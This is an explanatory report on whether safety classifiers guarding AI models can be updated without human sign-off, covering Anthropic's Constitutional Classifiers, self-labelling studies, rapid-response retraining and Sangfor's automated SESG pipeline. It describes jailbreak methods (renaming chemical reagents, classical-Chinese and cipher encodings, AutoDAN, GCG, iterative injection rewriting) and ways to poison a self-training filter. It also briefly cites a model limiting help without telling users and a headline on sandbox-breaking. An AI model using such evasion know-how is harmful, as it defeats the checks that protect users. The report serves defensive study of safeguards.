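# When can humans safely be removed from the update loop for safety classifiers?

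## What is an update to a safety classifier, and where does a person approve it?

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system as allowed or harmful. Companies use these classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't work reliably. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past the refusal training. When the classifier labels an input or output harmful, the service stops the answer or sends the request to a less capable model.

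A filter of this kind becomes outdated as attackers find new wordings, ordinary users bring new kinds of work, and the company puts a stronger model behind it. Engineers use the term "drift" for changes in the traffic or the attacks, which make a fixed filter less accurate. Developers therefore keep changing the filter. In this report, an update is any change to what the deployed filter blocks. Under human sign-off, a named person must approve an update before it takes effect. The question is when a company can safely do without that approval.

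### How one such filter works

Anthropic guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed, and generates synthetic training examples from it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which are under the strictest international weapons controls.

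The January 2026 version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, works in two stages. A linear probe screens everything. It is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes (its activations), so it costs almost nothing to run. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes on to a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This larger classifier reads the answer together with the question. That matters because the previous system judged answers on their own, and attackers had got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The final score is a weighted average of the two raw scores:

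$$z_{final} = 0.55 \cdot z_{probe} + 0.45 \cdot z_{classifier}$$

The probe can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm only sends the request to a larger classifier for a closer look. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of 10,000 requests, about 550 went to the larger classifier, with no person reading them, and five were refused.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a company runs a new version on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. The result is usually compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic's researchers reported for the earlier system in 2025, a fall of 87%. The fall is only about a third when measured against 0.073%, the production figure that Cunningham and colleagues give for their own build of the last-generation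 design. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%), but the final design was more robust and used much less computing power. People whom Anthropic engaged to attack it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the last-generation build. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company rolled out the upgraded system early in 2026.

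### Two errors and one threshold

A filter can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Since the classifier produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold at which blocking starts. Moving the threshold to reduce one error rate tends to increase the other.

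Take 10,000 requests, of which 9,980 are harmless and 20 harmful. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Block when the score is above | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | False negative rate | All requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 2.0% | 1 | 5% | 219 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.5% | 4 | 20% | 66 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.05% | 10 | 50% | 15 |

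Going down the table, the filter blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones, even though nobody has retrained the classifier. The last column, the flag rate, is the only one a company can measure directly from its traffic. It includes both correct and incorrect refusals. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, ten of the fifteen blocked requests were correctly blocked. The published 0.05% is also a flag rate, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries.

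Missed harmful requests are harder to count because they look like any other answered request. For much of their testing, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set thresholds so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and then used attacks by human testers to look for misses.

Setting the threshold is as much a policy decision as an engineering one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably benign, and calls this band a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, the general-access model it released in June 2026, than in any earlier launch. One benefit is that a minor jailbreak may unblock only requests in the margin, which are mostly harmless.

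### What an update can change

Moving the threshold is the smallest kind of update. It changes one number, needs no training, and is just as easy to undo. It shifts how many requests of each kind the filter blocks, across every topic the score covers, but it can't teach the filter to tell apart kinds of requests it confused before.

Retraining a safety classifier on new examples can lower both error rates, or lower one and raise the other without anyone noticing. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. Anthropic acknowledged that the change also causes more false alarms on routine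 coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). An earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), measured both effects. Retraining on the first half of a set of recorded attacks cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%, but it also unintentionally raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

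Changing the rule is a deeper update because it alters what counts as an error. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the August 2026 revision, in which the company rewrote the constitution to allow benign uses, asked inside and outside experts for comments, made new training data and retrained. Biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic published no rate for harmful requests that the new classifier misses, only that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. When Fable 5.2 followed in November, the public again got a figure only for blocked requests. It blocked 55% fewer in early tests, with safeguards that the company calls as strong as before, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*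 (Pogorelec, 2026).

A new harm category extends the filter to requests it previously ignored, so there is no record of past mistakes to test it against. Fable 5 launched with a category for requests about developing frontier AI models, and at first the system was meant to limit its help on these without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that, after an outcry, Anthropic made the intervention visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

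An update can also replace the base model, a term that can refer to two different models. Replacing the model from which the company builds the classifier may shift verdicts on any topic, even though no one wrote down an intended change. Replacing the model that the classifier guards doesn't change the written rules, but it makes each miss more dangerous if the new model is more capable. It also requires a new probe, because the probe reads one particular model's activations.

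Finally, an exemption list leaves the classifier unchanged but lifts its restrictions for chosen customers. This affects few accounts but may remove a protection from them entirely, and anyone who steals an exempt customer's access key gets the exemption too. In 2025 Anthropic vetted such users by hand for legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. By November 2026 the arrangement had become a product line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names, with Mythos open to organisations that apply through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

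Real releases combine these changes. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic changed the model being guarded, kept the biology safeguards, began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code, and widened the cybersecurity safety margin. Anyone who approves the new version of such a classifier is approving several decisions at once.

### The loop, and the places for a person in it

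The update loop is the cycle of finding a gap, labelling data, training, testing, releasing, monitoring and, if needed, rolling back. It is easiest to follow using a single jailbreak as an example.

Before a classifier can be fixed, somebody has to notice what it missed. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. It also hired firms to watch forums and black markets, and ran slower, stronger classifiers after the fact to catch what the live filter had missed. In ordinary machine learning, the trigger for an update doesn't have to be a report. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating machine learning systems, lists a fixed schedule, new data, a drop in accuracy and a marked shift in the traffic as triggers.

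One reported jailbreak is too little to train on, so a language model writes many variations of it, which are added to the training data with their labels. Training the new classifier took Anthropic 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. The tests covered known harmful questions, a bank of old attacks, and about 10,000 test cases that the company made by applying known jailbreak transformations to 25 biology questions. A release gate is a set of such tests that a new version must pass before release. Once a version passes, the company can use it on a small share of traffic and increase that share in steps (a staged rollout), watch how it behaves, and return to the previous version (a rollback) if something goes wrong.

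Training and testing together take less than three hours, but deployment could add days in some cases. Anthropic did not say how those days are spent, so human approval may account for most of the wait or hardly any of it.

A person can step in at five points:

1. Confirming the gap. Someone judges that a report is real and serious, and the rest of the loop then runs by itself. Anthropic has proposed something close to this for the most severe jailbreaks, where it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity.
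2. Checking the labels. A reviewer reads a sample of the new training examples and corrects mistakes before they reach the weights. Developers can also leave people out here: Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from another classifier, and found that these worked about as well as the labels from their synthetic data pipeline.
3. Approving the release. This is human sign-off proper. The finished version waits until a named person has looked at the results and agreed.
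4. Watching afterwards with a veto. The version goes live at once and a person can pull it back. Nobody waits, but a bad version acts on real traffic until someone notices.
5. Setting the tests in advance. People choose the test sets and the pass marks, and whatever passes goes out. At the middle of three levels of automation in Google Cloud's guide, engineers deploy a training pipeline by hand, and the pipeline then retrains and releases models automatically.

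A company can combine these, and outsiders can fill them too. In the June 2026 case, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the new safeguards before the model came back.

Approving an update is different from reviewing single verdicts, which is what people often mean by a "human in the loop", and a company could keep either kind of oversight without the other. Anthropic (2023), in an October 2024 entry on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, planned to escalate edge cases to human reviewers and, separately, to update its classifiers regularly using monitoring, bounties and attack testing. A reviewer of edge cases decides one conversation at a time, while a person who approves a new version decides how the classifier will treat every conversation from then on, including millions that no reviewer will open.

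The case for having a person approve every version starts with the fact that a faulty version affects every user at once. If the fault lets a class of harmful requests through, there will be no blocked users to complain about it. Automatic tests measure only what somebody thought to include. Some updates also decide what people may ask for, and a person needs to be accountable if that decision turns out badly. If deployment already takes days, an extra hour for review adds little delay.

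The first argument for fully automating updates within tested limits is that attackers can keep using a known jailbreak while its fix waits for approval. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten, so waiting a day for each fix could add substantially to that time. A reviewer who sees only the test results will also miss problems the tests don't cover. Deliberate human decisions can turn out badly too, as the reversal over frontier AI requests showed. People would still need to set the limits. For example, they could allow automatic approval only for updates that add examples of an already forbidden harm, pass every test and can be reversed within minutes.

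The disagreement is over how much harm waiting causes and how much approval prevents. Waiting causes the harm that passes through the gap each day, multiplied by the days of delay. Approval prevents the harm that a bad version would do before anyone reversed it, multiplied by the chance that the version is bad and the chance that the reviewer notices. If reviewers almost never notice bad versions, approval adds delay and prevents little harm. If the update only unblocks harmless requests, waiting leaves no gap for attackers to use, and a week's delay just frustrates some users.

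## Can a safety classifier keep itself current without new human labels?

Retraining a classifier takes new examples, each labelled harmful or harmless. Human labelling is slow and expensive. A company that wants to avoid it needs another source of labels, and the cheapest is the classifier it already has. Retraining a classifier on labels it assigned itself is called self-labelling. Over ten months of jailbreaks, self-labelling did as well as human labelling, even though a classifier that lets an attack through will also label that attack harmless. Live traffic may not meet the conditions under which this result held.

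Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, ran that test on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled those by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten attacks for each day from 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Each simulated attack had its own harmful request, so the same template could recur with a different request.

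A detector trained on the first month of this traffic and never updated missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the performance of hate-speech filters also dropped sharply on data from long after training.

### Retraining on the classifier's own verdicts

The method has four steps:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to tell attacks from harmless prompts.
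2. Over the next week, this classifier labels every new prompt.
3. The researchers add the week's prompts to the training set and treat the classifier's labels as correct.
4. They retrain on everything collected so far, and the new version labels the following week.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with no further human labels. Weekly self-labelling caught 99.7% of attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate. Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt also caught 99.7%, while the unchanged detector caught 95.8%. In the last month, self-labelling still caught 99.7%, whether the researchers retrained weekly or monthly.

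Live traffic would be harder, partly because attacks are rarer. About one prompt in six in this collection is an attack. At the reported error rates, the classifier would correctly label almost 3,900 attacks and mislabel about 20 harmless prompts as attacks, so nearly all its attack labels would be right. In the previous section's hypothetical traffic, 20 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, so the same error rates would give about 20 correct attack labels and 10 wrong ones. If attacks were ten times rarer than that, wrong labels would outnumber right ones five to one. A company could require a higher score before it trusts an attack label, but then fewer new attacks would reach the training set.

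Choosing the threshold also takes some human labels. Comparing detectors at a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% requires knowing which prompts are harmless. A live service also has to set its threshold in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, warns that a threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may give a very different false positive rate on another. So people would probably still have to label some recent harmless traffic, even if the classifier never trained on it.

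### Where self-labelling fell short

Piet and colleagues then varied the method to find its limits. The table shows the share of attacks caught with weekly retraining at a 1% false positive rate.

| Variation | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method: one month of initial human labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial human labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
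| Retraining only on the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not reported |
| Training only a small layer added to a frozen model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| A smaller model, TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

With only one week of human labels to start from, self-labelling did worse than not updating the detector at all. Performance fell further with less frequent retraining, to 96.7% with monthly updates and 96.3% with bimonthly updates.

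The half-point gap between self-labelling and the fixed detector is weak evidence that either is better, because the researchers ran these variations only once and the fixed detector's score in the main experiment had a margin of error of two points. At a 0.3% false positive rate the order reverses, with self-labelling catching 97.3% of attacks and the fixed detector 95.5%. The evidence that human labels work better than self-labelling is stronger. A detector that started from one week of labels and then got human labels caught 99.8% of attacks, so self-labelling missed about twelve times as many.

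Retraining only on uncertain prompts was meant to save computing, but with the most uncertain tenth of the data, the detector caught only 96.8%. This is probably because the classifier makes most of its mistakes on prompts it is unsure about, so selecting them fills the training set with its worst labels. The small added layer also failed because of errors in its own labels. It was able to learn the new attacks, since it reached 99.9% with human labels.

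The self-labelled detector failed most clearly on new kinds of attack. The collection contained no examples of AutoDAN or GCG, two automated methods of searching for text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers and 14% of the GCG prompts that did.

### Slow drift and sudden novelty

The speed of change matters a great deal, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose a classifier scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and labels it an attack above 0.5. It was trained on role-play jailbreaks, which it scores at 0.95. A month later users have reworded them, and the new versions score 0.8. The classifier still labels these correctly, and retraining on those labels raises their scores again. It also raises the scores of later rewordings, which the original classifier would have scored at 0.6 and then 0.4. The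 original classifier would miss the 0.4 version, but one retrained every month only has to handle a month's change at a time.

Suppose attackers switch to machine-generated strings that score 0.1. The classifier labels them harmless, and the next retraining on those labels reinforces the error. Malware researchers call this self-poisoning. A rule that accepts only confident labels doesn't help, because the classifier is confident in these wrong labels.

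In the 2023 data, the fixed detector's confidence on new jailbreaks declined slowly, which fits the first pattern. But the data may understate drift. Most of the attacks come from 76 templates, so a template that the classifier has labelled correctly once can return for months with only the harmful request changed. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how much such familiarity can matter for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the material an AI system reads. The detector scored 100% on a random sample of the data, where 70% of the test items began with the same 50 characters as a training item. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types withheld from training.

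More recent attacks on web-browsing agents have changed steadily. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates 30,552 distinct prompt injections that a deployed agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, and sorts them by type of attack, position on the page and the attacker's goal. By the end of 2025, 481 combinations of these three features had appeared. Another 133 appeared over the next nine months, spread across many attack types. One type, in which the attacker tries to change the agent's role, grew from 21.4% of new injections to 34.8%. Much of this change consists of new combinations of known elements, which self-labelling might be able to track. However, the researchers found candidate injections using an existing classifier and 25 text patterns, so an entirely new attack that both missed would not be in the data.

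Ideally, a company would let the classifier label its own data while change is slow and bring in people when change speeds up. That requires an alarm that detects the dangerous changes. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested several alarms on a filter for toxic comments, comparing earlier comments with later ones. Their measure of overall change in wording reached 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30, and the share of comments that the filter called toxic hardly moved. Yet the share of all comments that were toxic and missed by the filter rose by 1.2 percentage points. The researchers could see this because they had the true labels, which a live service often gets late or never. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), about a filter that updates itself in production, similarly objects that harmful content resembling ordinary traffic may never set off a novelty alarm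 meant to trigger an update.

Xin and colleagues also retrained their filter on 800 examples with true labels, most of them likely mistakes or borderline cases. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. On a second dataset, of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers, it rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. Hard examples hurt the self-labelled jailbreak detector but helped here, most likely because the labels were correct. A company with only a few hours of human labelling available could use them well on likely mistakes and borderline cases.

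Self-labelling also can't implement a rule change, however slow the drift. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. When Anthropic decided in August 2026 to allow more biology questions, its old classifier would have mislabelled the questions the company wanted to unblock. Someone had to write the new rule and produce labels that followed it.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

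For attacks that look like nothing seen before, Piet and colleagues built a second system, which ignores the wording of a prompt and tests what the prompt does. A universal jailbreak has a reusable wrapper around a particular harmful request. If the wrapper really works, it should also work with other requests. The system checks this in stages:

1. A moderation model reads the chatbot's answer, and only prompts that got a harmful answer go further.
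2. A language model separates the wrapper from the request. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a chatbot.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers avoids the common mistake of treating repeated answers as different harms. With some long prompts, the chatbot ignores the new request and answers the original one ten times, which produces ten harmful answers but only one kind of harm.

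On the main collection, this monitor did worse than the self-labelled detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate. It did far better than that detector on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. It needed no labelled jailbreaks for training, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months.

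The monitor still depends on its first-stage moderation model. Attackers who got Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" might get past that stage, because the answer looks innocent on its own. A 1% false positive rate also means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues therefore doubt that the monitor is suitable for retraining a classifier automatically, and suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts. The analysts could then add confirmed attacks to the training data, though the researchers do not report testing that step.

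In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) look for new attack methods across a run of prompts instead of in a single prompt. Their first detector uses numbers from inside the guarded model to compare the last ten attack prompts with each known attack method, and raises an alarm after three comparisons in a row find no match. It recognised 45.8% of unseen methods, while a second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole history, recognised 64.8%. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt for stricter review. Added to two existing filters, this stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The method assumes that the stream contains only attacks, so a company would first have to separate them from ordinary traffic.

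### From one confirmed attack to a thousand examples

Once somebody has confirmed a new attack, the classifier can learn it without anyone labelling hundreds of prompts. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Rapid Response*, and Anthropic's later update loop includes the same step. The researchers asked a language model to summarise how an observed jailbreak worked and then write prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. Nobody had to label these prompts, because the researchers had asked for attacks. They made 1,000 attempts to generate prompts for each attack method, then fine-tuned an input classifier on the results together with harmless prompts.

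Across six attack methods, with one observed example of each, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. In one such test, the classifier trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code and then faced requests in Morse code. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers repeated the one observed example instead, 12% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

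Fast repair covers the case where self-labelling is weakest, but only after someone or something has spotted the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise successful attacks after the model has answered. They warn that fast repair may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do serious damage. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because a fix on the second day can still prevent most of the harm.

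### Attackers who respond to the filter

The most limiting assumption behind the jailbreak result is that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design prompts to get around it. Piet and colleagues also restrict the test to single prompts, written by people, that work for many harmful requests. They left out automated attacks because they considered them rarer, costly and dependent on expertise. Users in 2023 were trying to get past ChatGPT's own refusals, not a classifier from this experiment, so the drift in the data shows how jailbreaks change when nobody is trying to evade the classifier being tested.

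A determined attacker would look for the sudden jump that self-labelling can't follow, and that search no longer needs much human work. Chen and colleagues built a system that tries an injection on a browsing agent, has a language model study why it failed, and rewrites it until it works or the attempts run out. Injections that originally succeeded on only a few percent of tasks succeeded on up to 95% after rewriting. These figures measure how often agents followed injected instructions, not how often classifiers missed them, but they show that testing on fixed attacks reveals little about how a system would fare against an attacker who gets feedback.

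An attacker who knows that the filter trains on its own labels can also send it prompts chosen to corrupt the next version, as spammers have done to spam filters. The 99.7% figure does not measure how well self-labelling would withstand such an attack.

### Longer tests on malware filters

Malware detection has much longer records, and attackers do try to evade its filters. The comparison is imperfect because malware classifiers read features of software files and are far simpler than language models. In the jailbreak experiment, the smaller model gained only about a point from its own labels, so malware results may be too pessimistic for a large safety classifier.

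The most encouraging result comes from *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), which covers five and a half years of Android apps. *ADAPT* trained classifiers on one year of labelled apps, then retrained them every month on their own labels. Without updates, a neural network missed 49.9% of malware on average. It missed 29.4% when retrained on its own labels and 14.4% when retrained on true labels, so self-labelling achieved a little over half the improvement that true labels did. Self-labelling also cut the false positive rate from 1.67% to 0.81%.

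As safeguards, their method sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless apps, because malware changes faster, and adjusts them each month. It also keeps the original human-labelled examples in every round of training. However, the researchers chose the settings using six further months of labelled data, so the process still relied on some new labels.

Cruder self-labelling failed badly in the same comparison. A method called Adaptive Random Forest ended up flagging 91.8% of harmless Windows files, and it missed 80% of PDF malware. An ordinary random forest that nobody updated flagged 3.5% of harmless Windows files and missed 3.3% of PDF malware. Adaptive Random Forest was one of two methods tested that worked without the original labelled data, and those two had the highest false positive rates on the Windows files.

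*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for self-labelling. It tested two simple self-labelling rules on Windows files from 2017 and 2018 and Android apps from 2020 to mid-2022, with different models and different amounts of self-labelled data. All 24 combinations caught less malware than the same models without retraining, although some of the differences were tiny. On the Windows files, at a 1% false positive rate, the fixed classifier caught 56.6% of malware, the self-labelled versions caught between 47.4% and 52.3%, and retraining with true labels for every file caught 86.7%. The Windows files were a hard test because self-labelling relies on gradual drift, and these data change abruptly where two collections with different sampling methods meet.

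A modest amount of human labelling recovered almost all of the loss. With true labels for only the 10% of Windows files it was least sure about, the classifier caught 85.5% of malware. On the Android data, 10% is roughly 1,400 apps a quarter. Very small shares were less reliable. At 1%, some ways of choosing the files left the classifier worse than if it had not been retrained.

Minnei and colleagues found that self-labels helped when the classifier was retrained on a small set of human labels before it labelled any of the remaining files itself. When people had labelled 1% of the Android apps or 2% of the Windows files, adding self-labels worked better than using human labels alone. When people had labelled 10%, self-labels added little and sometimes introduced errors.

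## How much of the update process is automated in production?

Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, sells other businesses a safety classifier for their AI systems. Since April 2026 it has updated this classifier mainly through SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a system that needs about two hours of human work per update. People confirm that a new threat is real and describe it. Software then writes training examples, checks them, retrains the classifier and tests whether the result is good enough to release. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, published in August 2026, describes six of these updates, each prompted by something the classifier had let through in live customer traffic. The classifier never labels its own training data, so SESG avoids the main weakness of self-labelling.

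### One update from start to finish

An update begins when the blue team, Sangfor's defensive security staff, confirms a gap in the filter. The team learns about new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Reports of new kinds of harm come mostly from customers. A bank, for example, might report that requests for help with gambling are getting through.

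SESG also looks for unfamiliar topics automatically. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. If that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training examples, SESG sets the conversation aside. It groups similar conversations among those set aside and alerts the blue team once a group has at least 30 members. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in the traffic, or noise.

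For every confirmed threat, the team supplies at least 30 examples and a written description of what separates harmful from harmless content. In the gambling case, coaching someone to bet or cheat is harmful, while analysing gambling for a regulator or discouraging it is harmless.

Three language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually split evenly between Chinese and English. Nobody has to label them one by one because the system sets each label before generating the text, much as in the Rapid Response method. When the threat is a new kind of harm, all the harmless examples cover the same subject and closely resemble harmful ones. If they were unrelated, the classifier could do well in training just by blocking every mention of the subject, such as gambling. After its own retraining raised false positives, Anthropic similarly suggested adding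 more harmless examples about advanced biology.

When the threat is a new jailbreak technique, SESG works out the technique's rewriting rules from examples. It then applies them to plainly worded requests from a collection of more than 100,000 that Sangfor's staff had already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its label because the rewriting doesn't change how harmful it is. For example, one technique disguises requests in classical Chinese, but a request for instructions to make an explosive is just as harmful in that form.

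A second AI agent checks that each example in the batch has the right format and that its label matches the boundary the blue team set. For a jailbreak technique, it also checks that the examples cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories and that near misses make up 20–30% of the harmless ones. Anything that fails goes back for repair.

The next step shifts the training data toward the deployed classifier's mistakes. SESG runs the classifier eight times on each example and counts the example as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones for balance: up to half as many as the hard ones for the label that the classifier handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

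In the gambling update, 2,080 of the 4,000 examples were hard, and SESG added 660 easy ones. The original classifier had caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard examples were harmful. Although the labels were mostly correct, training on the hard examples alone produced a classifier that wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless test items. Adding the easy examples reduced that to 1.5%, and the classifier caught 98.9% of harmful test items.

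Finally, SESG trains a new classifier on the new examples and those it kept from all earlier updates. It starts from the original base model each time instead of adjusting the version in use. This takes more computing, but if an update goes wrong, the company can discard it and nothing from it carries over into the next one.

### The release gate

SESG decides what to do with the new version from its F1 score, which combines two things: how many of the harmful items the filter catches, and how many of the items it blocks are really harmful. On a scale from 0 to 100,

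$$F_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of harmful items caught, *FP* the number of harmless items wrongly blocked, and *FN* the number of harmful items missed. A perfect filter scores 100. SESG measures this separately for the new threat and for every earlier one.

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate the training data again |
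| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Any other result | Run a corrective training stage and test again |

In the corrective stage, the classifier labels examples repeatedly and receives a reward for correct answers, with a larger penalty for missing something harmful than for raising a false alarm. Two of the six published updates needed this stage. The first, for classical Chinese, rose from 92.65 to 96.65 and passed. If a version still falls short after this stage, SESG counts a second failure and hands the threat to the blue team.

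Filters with very different error rates can pass the same F1 threshold. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, a filter that blocks nothing by mistake can miss 47 harmful items and still score just over 95. So can a filter that catches everything harmful but wrongly blocks 52 harmless items. The first would let through nearly one attack in ten, and the second would annoy a lot of customers. A company that cares more about one of these errors would need a separate limit for each.

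The 5-point allowance is measured against the previous version, so small losses could add up over many updates. They didn't in the six published updates, where no earlier threat lost as much as one point in a single update. The published rule also leaves out six public benchmarks that Sangfor tracks to check the filter's general competence. On one of them, OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the score fell by four points in the gambling update and recovered most of the loss in the next update.

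### Two months of results

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had 15 new threats to add to its filter, and SESG dealt with 14 of them. An update took 16 hours, or 24 if it needed the corrective stage. The 16 hours consist of two hours of human work, about five for generating data, three for checking and rebalancing it, and six for training. The blue team had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat to label data, train, review the failures and try again by hand, and could handle three or four threats a month.

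These times start when the blue team begins confirming a threat, so they exclude the days or weeks in which it may have gone unnoticed. Faster training doesn't shorten that period.

The improvement in accuracy looks real. On false claims about which country a territory belongs to, F1 rose from 24.6 to 99.0 in the update aimed at that threat. But these scores come from Sangfor's own traffic, and the company also used F1 to decide when a version was ready. A fairer test is a set of attacks that the researchers rebuilt from other people's published methods, one for each of the three jailbreak techniques. The final version scored 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 on them, far better than the original classifier, but two of these scores would have missed the release threshold.

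SESG failed on only one threat, an attack in a low-resource language, which has little text available for training language models. The models that write the examples were weak in that language, so the training data was poor and the update failed twice. The failure was fairly harmless because the tests revealed the problem and people took over. It would have been worse if the tests had been as poor as the training data, which could happen unnoticed at a company that generated both with the same models. Sangfor drew its published test sets from real traffic, and the blue team added a few harmless cases.

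SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the 14 successes provide little evidence about attacks that build up over a long conversation.

### The work that people kept

The researchers say humans confirm threats and take over when SESG can't fix one. They could have automated confirmation, since the system already finds groups of unfamiliar conversations, but they kept it manual so that the examples stay clean and the system is hard to poison.

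An attacker might exploit an automatic trigger. For example, a company could sabotage a competitor's product by sending it dozens of similar, harmless questions on an unusual topic. If the system treated any large group of unfamiliar messages as a new kind of harm, it would generate thousands of training examples and learn to block ordinary customers who asked about the topic. A person reading the messages would probably notice that they were harmless. The published experiments measure accuracy and speed, not resistance to poisoning, so the protection that human review offers is inferred and hasn't been tested directly.

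Confirmation also matters because every later step depends on it, and two hours of human judgement determine the labels of 4,000 examples. The agent that checks the training examples works from the same description as the agent that writes them. If the blue team forgot to exempt material that discourages gambling, the writing agent might produce such material as examples of harmful content, and the checking agent would have no reason to flag them.

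Some of that judgement is about policy. Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where customers use the filter, and include damaging the country's reputation and subverting state power. When the blue team confirms that false claims about territory are a new kind of harm, it decides what people may say to a chatbot as well as whether the filter has a technical weakness.

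An update prompted by a missed threat can also make the filter more permissive. The original classifier already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it wrongly blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. The role-play update barely changed the detection rate but cut wrongful blocks to 1.7%, so customers would mostly have noticed that fewer of their harmless prompts were blocked.

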